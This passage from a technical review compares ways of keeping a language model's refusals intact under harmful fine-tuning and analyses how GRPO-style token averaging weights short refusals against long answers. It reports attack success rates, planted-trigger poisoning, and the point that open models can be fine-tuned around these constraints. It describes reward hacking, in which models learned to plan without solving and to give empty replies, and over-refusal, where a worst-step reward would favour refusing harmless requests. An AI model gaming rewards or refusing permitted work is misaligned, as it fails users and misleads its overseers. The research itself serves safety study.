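PACT and the constrained loss differ in more than their use of words or positions, so PACT's lead doesn't show that words are the better guide. Wang and colleagues also tested PACT by adding its parts one at a time, and they ran the constrained loss on the same data, which allows a closer comparison. They fine-tuned Qwen to sort news articles by topic, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data. The columns show attack success on three sets of harmful requests.

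| Method | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position-weighted constrained loss | 16.9% | 20.0% | 45.5% |
| KL term on all words | 36.7% | 35.0% | 73.0% |
| KL term on the 50 words | 25.9% | 28.0% | 69.0% |
| The same, weighted by score | 18.9% | 23.5% | 51.5% |
| The same, with predictions made without the request | 6.7% | 5.5% | 10.5% |
| Full PACT, in which those predictions fade with position | 5.8% | 9.0% | 13.5% |

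With only the 50 words and their weights, PACT was slightly less safe than the position-weighted loss on all three sets. The big improvement came from adding the predictions made without the request. Wang and colleagues didn't combine those predictions with a KL term on all words, so we can't tell whether the restriction to 50 words is necessary. Safety also stayed fairly stable when they raised the number of words from 50 to 1,600.

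*Guardrails in Logit Space* (Bach and Tran, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that the exact words matter. Bach and Tran penalize changes in the raw scores of "I", "cannot" or "can't" at every position during fine-tuning. After Llama 2 was trained on 100 harmful examples, 62.3% of its responses were harmful without the penalty, and none were harmful with the penalty on either "I" or "cannot". Applying the penalty to randomly chosen words also improved safety after training on harmless data. A model computes all its word scores from the same internal activity, so holding a few of them steady may limit how much the whole model can change. If so, almost any words would work for this penalty, even though random words had no effect in Wang and colleagues' boosting test.

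The two approaches fail in different situations. A constraint on the first five tokens makes it harder to learn any task whose answers need an unusual opening, and it gives little protection after the opening. A constraint on particular words applies throughout the answer. PACT kept attack success on HarmBench at 5.5% when the added training examples contained refusal-like wording followed by harmful content, compared with 95.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. But a word list covers only the wordings it includes. A refusal in another language would use different words, and the most heavily protected words, such as "I" and "can", are also needed for ordinary tasks.

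### Who chooses the loss

All these constraints work only if the person running the fine-tuning uses them. Qi and colleagues propose theirs for services where a company trains the model and the customer supplies only the data, and Tian and colleagues assume the same arrangement. Every model in these experiments is open, so a hostile user can avoid the constraints by downloading one and fine-tuning it with the ordinary loss.

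Developers who want to keep their model's refusals have a reason to use a constraint, but a simple one may be enough. PACT takes 60% more training time and 82% more memory than ordinary fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues' change to the data adds less than 3% to training time, and warm-up adds almost nothing.

A developer can also make refusal more durable before releasing a model, and that protection doesn't depend on the loss someone else picks later. Qi and colleagues repeated their tests on the Llama 2 model they had trained on recovery examples. After ordinary fine-tuning on summarization, attacks on it succeeded 2.1% of the time, compared with 23.4% for the standard model. It was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on hostile data, with attack success reaching 55.2% after training on harmful examples and 80.0% with the planted trigger. These figures are for plain requests. Zhang and colleagues'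 test on Gemma 2 suggests that the ability to refuse midway through an answer may be more fragile.

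## Averaging by token, by response or by worst step in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training responses, which can differ greatly in length. Averaging within each response gives a short refusal as much weight as a long harmful answer, while averaging over all tokens gives the refusal very little. Researchers who compared these two rules on mathematics and code found neither consistently better, but they didn't measure refusal. A third rule, judging a response by its worst step, has been tested only on mathematics. The closest thing to a safety test used a method that divides a reward among sentences, but in that test a reward model only picked the better of two answers.

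### Three ways to average

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now a common way to train language models by reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of responses to the same request, and each response gets a reward. GRPO calculates each response's advantage A by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A is positive if the response did better than average.

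Every token in the response gets the same advantage, A. Apart from a cap on how far a probability can move in one step, token t contributes A · log p_t, where p_t is the token's probability, and training raises the total of these terms. This makes tokens in good responses more likely and tokens in bad ones less likely.

GRPO averages the terms within each response, then across responses. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, average over all the tokens in the group instead. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, divide by a constant M, such as the maximum response length, and call their version Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". For G responses with lengths L₁ to L_G, the weights are:

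| Rule | Weight on each token of response i | Total weight of response i |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1/(G · L_i) | 1/G |
| DAPO | 1/(L₁ + … + L_G) | L_i/(L₁ + … + L_G) |
| Dr. GRPO | 1/(G · M) | L_i/(G · M) |

Within one group, DAPO and Dr. GRPO both weight all tokens equally and differ only in scale. Liu, Chen and colleagues derive Dr. GRPO from the gradient of the expected reward, which sums the token terms without dividing by response length.

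Dividing by length has the same effect as multiplying each response's advantage by 1/L_i. A correct answer then scores higher if it is short. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 scores −1/480 at 480 tokens and −1/960 at 960, so padding it improves the score. Division by length also changes Young's result that the gradient vanishes once harm is settled, because the score still depends on the answer's length after that point. Later tokens therefore get a gradient for lengthening a bad answer or cutting short a good one.

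### Measured effects on length and accuracy

Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer under both methods as rewards rose, but under GRPO they kept growing after the rise in rewards had slowed. Wrong answers were substantially shorter under Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison tests two changes at once.

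The same length bias also occurs outside GRPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, and found that all five averaged within each response, although PPO's formula sums over tokens.

Yu and colleagues describe a related problem. Very long responses often contained gibberish or repetition, and averaging within each response penalised those tokens too weakly, so response length and randomness grew. Averaging over all tokens made the growth healthier but raised the score on a mathematics competition only from 41 to 42, while their full set of changes raised it from 30 to 50.

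Penalised answers seem to drive much of the growth in response length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a related training method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect answers than when it used only correct ones. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), a small Qwen 3 model trained with GRPO's average wrote longer answers when it was wrong than when it was right, but this could also be because harder questions need more work. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the length bias matters little in GRPO, because rewarded and penalised responses roughly balance, but matters more in a variant that uses the probability of the whole response.

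The reward can also make answers longer. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that GRPO training on general preferences doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on one test, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. It attributes this to the model exploiting a reward that favoured long answers. Training with a modified reward kept the average at 1,178 tokens.

*Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-controlled comparison of the averages, because it kept everything else in the training identical. It also tests a compromise that averages over tokens separately for the rewarded and the penalised responses, then weights the two results by the number of responses in each group. The table shows accuracy at the end of training, averaged over six tests of mathematics and code.

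| Model and training problems | By response | By token | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

Averaging by response gave higher final accuracy than averaging by token in three of the four runs. But averaging by token reached a higher peak accuracy during training in three of the four, so the ranking depends on when training stops. Huang, Zeng and colleagues write that their compromise is consistently better, but it had the highest final accuracy in only three runs and the highest peak in two.

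They explain why response length matters so much when losses are averaged by token. When each response is either right or wrong, GRPO gives the rewarded and penalised responses advantages of equal total size. Averaging by response keeps these totals equal. Averaging by token multiplies each total by the average length of its responses, so the side with the longer responses dominates.

### A 20-token refusal and a 480-token answer

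Refusals are usually much shorter than harmful answers. The bare refusals in Kim and Kim's training data averaged 89 characters, and the fixed refusals in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) averaged 17 words. Suppose a model responds to a harmful request once with a 20-token refusal, which has an advantage of 1, and once with a 480-token harmful answer, which has an advantage of −1.

| | By response | By token | Constant, M = 1,000 |
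|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on each refusal token | 0.025 | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| Weight on each answer token | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| Refusal's share of the total weight | 50% | 4% | 4% |

The 4% doesn't depend on how many responses of each kind the group contains, because the advantages on the two sides always balance. These figures and the consequences that follow come from arithmetic rather than an empirical finding.

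Averaging by token puts 96% of the weight on making the words of the harmful answer less likely. Most of those words come after the answer has become harmful, where by Young's result the gradient averages zero and extra weight mostly adds noise. The first token matters most, since that is where the model either refuses or complies. If both openings have a probability of one half, the two responses together raise the score of the refusal's first token by 0.013 under averaging by response and by 0.002 under averaging by token.

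With averaging by token, the model would therefore probably take longer to learn to refuse. The real difference may be smaller than this factor of 6.5, because common optimisers rescale the gradient before each step.

Averaging by response would also make the model unlearn mistaken refusals faster. If the request is harmless, the refusal gets the negative advantage, and its tokens again get 24 times the weight of the answer's tokens. A rewarded refusal of 20 tokens also gets five times as much weight per token as a 100-token refusal that includes an explanation. Training would therefore push the model towards short refusals on harmful requests, and towards longer ones wherever it still refuses by mistake.

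Short refusals are not necessarily less safe. Among 998 refusals in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, longer ones did not score as safer. Losing the explanation could matter more than losing length, because Kim and Kim found that training on explanations without a stock phrase reduces over-refusal. Even a short refusal can include an explanation, though. Kim and Kim also trained on explanations cut to one sentence, which averaged 98 characters, and concluded that length alone doesn't account for the difference.

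### Noisy gradients and credit for each sentence

Long responses have noisier gradients, which is a good reason to give them less weight. In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-7B answer one mathematics question 128 times and compared each answer's gradient with the average. The squared deviation grew in proportion to the answer's length.

They then worked out which weights give the least noise for a fixed total weight. If the noise is proportional to length, the best weights are proportional to 1/L_i. On a number puzzle, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with their method needed 375 steps to match the accuracy that DAPO reached after 1,000.

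He, Luo and colleagues describe their estimate as unbiased, but it is unbiased only if short and long responses have the same gradient on average. This condition fails badly in refusal training, where short responses are mostly refusals and long ones are mostly answers. Within a group, weights proportional to 1/L_i also differ from GRPO's only in scale, so they keep GRPO's length bias. Users can weaken the dependence on length with a setting between 0 and 1, and at 0 the method is Dr. GRPO.

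*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that in RLHF, if all tokens share a single reward and their gradients don't tend to cancel, the expected squared size of the summed gradient grows at least in proportion to the number of tokens. The squared size for the 480-token answer would be at least 24 times that for the 20-token refusal, so the size itself would be at least about 5 times as large. Averaging within each response can reverse this. If the token gradients are uncorrelated, the refusal's gradient becomes about 5 times as large as the answer's.

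Their remedy is to divide the reward among the sentences of a response, then among the tokens of each sentence. To estimate how much a sentence matters, the method deletes one word at a time, up to three times per sentence, and measures how the reward model's score changes. A small network then sets the shares of the tokens. If w_t is token t's share of the whole reward and the average share is w̄, the token's advantage is

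A_t = A · [ (1 − λ) + λ · clip(w_t / w̄) ]

Here λ sets how far the method departs from equal weights, and clip keeps the ratio within fixed limits.

Chen and colleagues argue that dividing up a fixed reward weakens the link between length and gradient size, but the formula they train with mostly restores it. Since w_t/w̄ averages 1 over the response, the advantages of a 480-token answer still add up to 480 · A, apart from the clipping. The method therefore mainly redistributes credit among the tokens. For a one-sentence refusal, the first stage does nothing, and the method only weights tokens within the sentence.

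One experiment trained Gemma 2 9B on HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. In the first 1,000 steps, the training objective changed by an average of 0.011 per step with ordinary RLHF and 0.001 with the alternative method. Late in training, the averages were 0.011 with ordinary RLHF and 0.007 with the alternative. The reported spreads are larger than these averages, so the improvement is uncertain.

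Assigning credit more finely did not always help. In one run with a high learning rate, the training reward fell below zero with two earlier methods that assign credit directly to tokens, but stayed fairly stable with S2T-RLHF. Rewards for whole responses are noisy, and splitting them very finely can concentrate the noise on a few tokens.

Chen and colleagues also tested the S2T-RLHF model on the harmful requests in AdvBench. A reward model scored its answers higher than those from ordinary RLHF in 52.5% of cases and lower in 43.4%. Compared with one of the token-level methods, its answers scored higher in 44.4% of cases and lower in 49.6%. A higher-scoring answer isn't necessarily a refusal, and Chen and colleagues report neither refusal rates nor attack success.

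### Valuing a chain of steps by its weakest one

For reasoning tasks, developers can train a process reward model, which scores every step of a solution. Reinforcement learning normally values a step by adding its score to the scores of all later steps. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) found that this sum led models to write steps that score well without solving the problem.

They give an example from training in which three planning steps come before six solution steps, some of them wrong. The values they report imply step scores of 0.97, 0.75, 0.99, 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32. Summing the scores from each step to the end gives the planning steps values of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and gives every solution step a negative value. Training therefore makes planning more likely and solving less likely, and the model learns to plan without attempting an answer.

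Cheng and colleagues instead value a step by the lowest score from that step onwards. Steps after the worst one get a value of zero, since they can't have caused it. To do this with ordinary training code, they multiply each score r_i by a weight before adding:

weight of step i = exp(−r_i/T) / ( exp(−r₁/T) + … + exp(−rₙ/T) )

When the temperature T is close to 0, only the worst step keeps its score. At the paper's setting of 0.1, the worst step in the example gets 82% of the weight and the second worst gets 15%. All the steps up to the worst one then have negative values, so the planning steps are no longer rewarded for leading to a wrong solution.

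These are the same softmax weights as in the gradient of mellowmax, with 1/T in place of ω and the signs of the scores reversed. But Cheng and colleagues use the weights to average the scores themselves, which makes the total a Boltzmann soft minimum. In the example, this soft minimum is −0.66, close to the true minimum of −0.70, while the corresponding mellowmax value is −0.50.

The Boltzmann form still has the fault that improving a step can lower the total. If the second-worst step improves from −0.53 to −0.43, the total falls slightly, from −0.66 to −0.67. Its closeness to the minimum may well outweigh this. Unlike mellowmax, the method also uses the order of the steps, since it penalizes the steps before a mistake but not those after it.

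On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with summed scores collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics tests had dropped to about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. Training with the soft minimum produced a best saved model that reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training that only checked final answers, and took about 30% as many steps to reach the same accuracy on one test.

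Adding answer checks for a tenth of the problems raised the average score to 53.3%. The gain came entirely from one test, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The combined score on the other four tests stayed about the same.

The soft minimum delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. At training step 270, the model trained only on step scores began to give empty or irrelevant replies, such as "Thank you." Such a reply contains no bad step, so its minimum score is high.

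A similar problem could arise in safety training. If each step of an answer has an independent 5% chance of getting a bad score, a 20-step answer has a 64% chance of getting at least one bad score, compared with 5% for a one-step refusal. A worst-step rule would favour refusal, even for harmless requests, unless the reward also counted whether the answer was useful.
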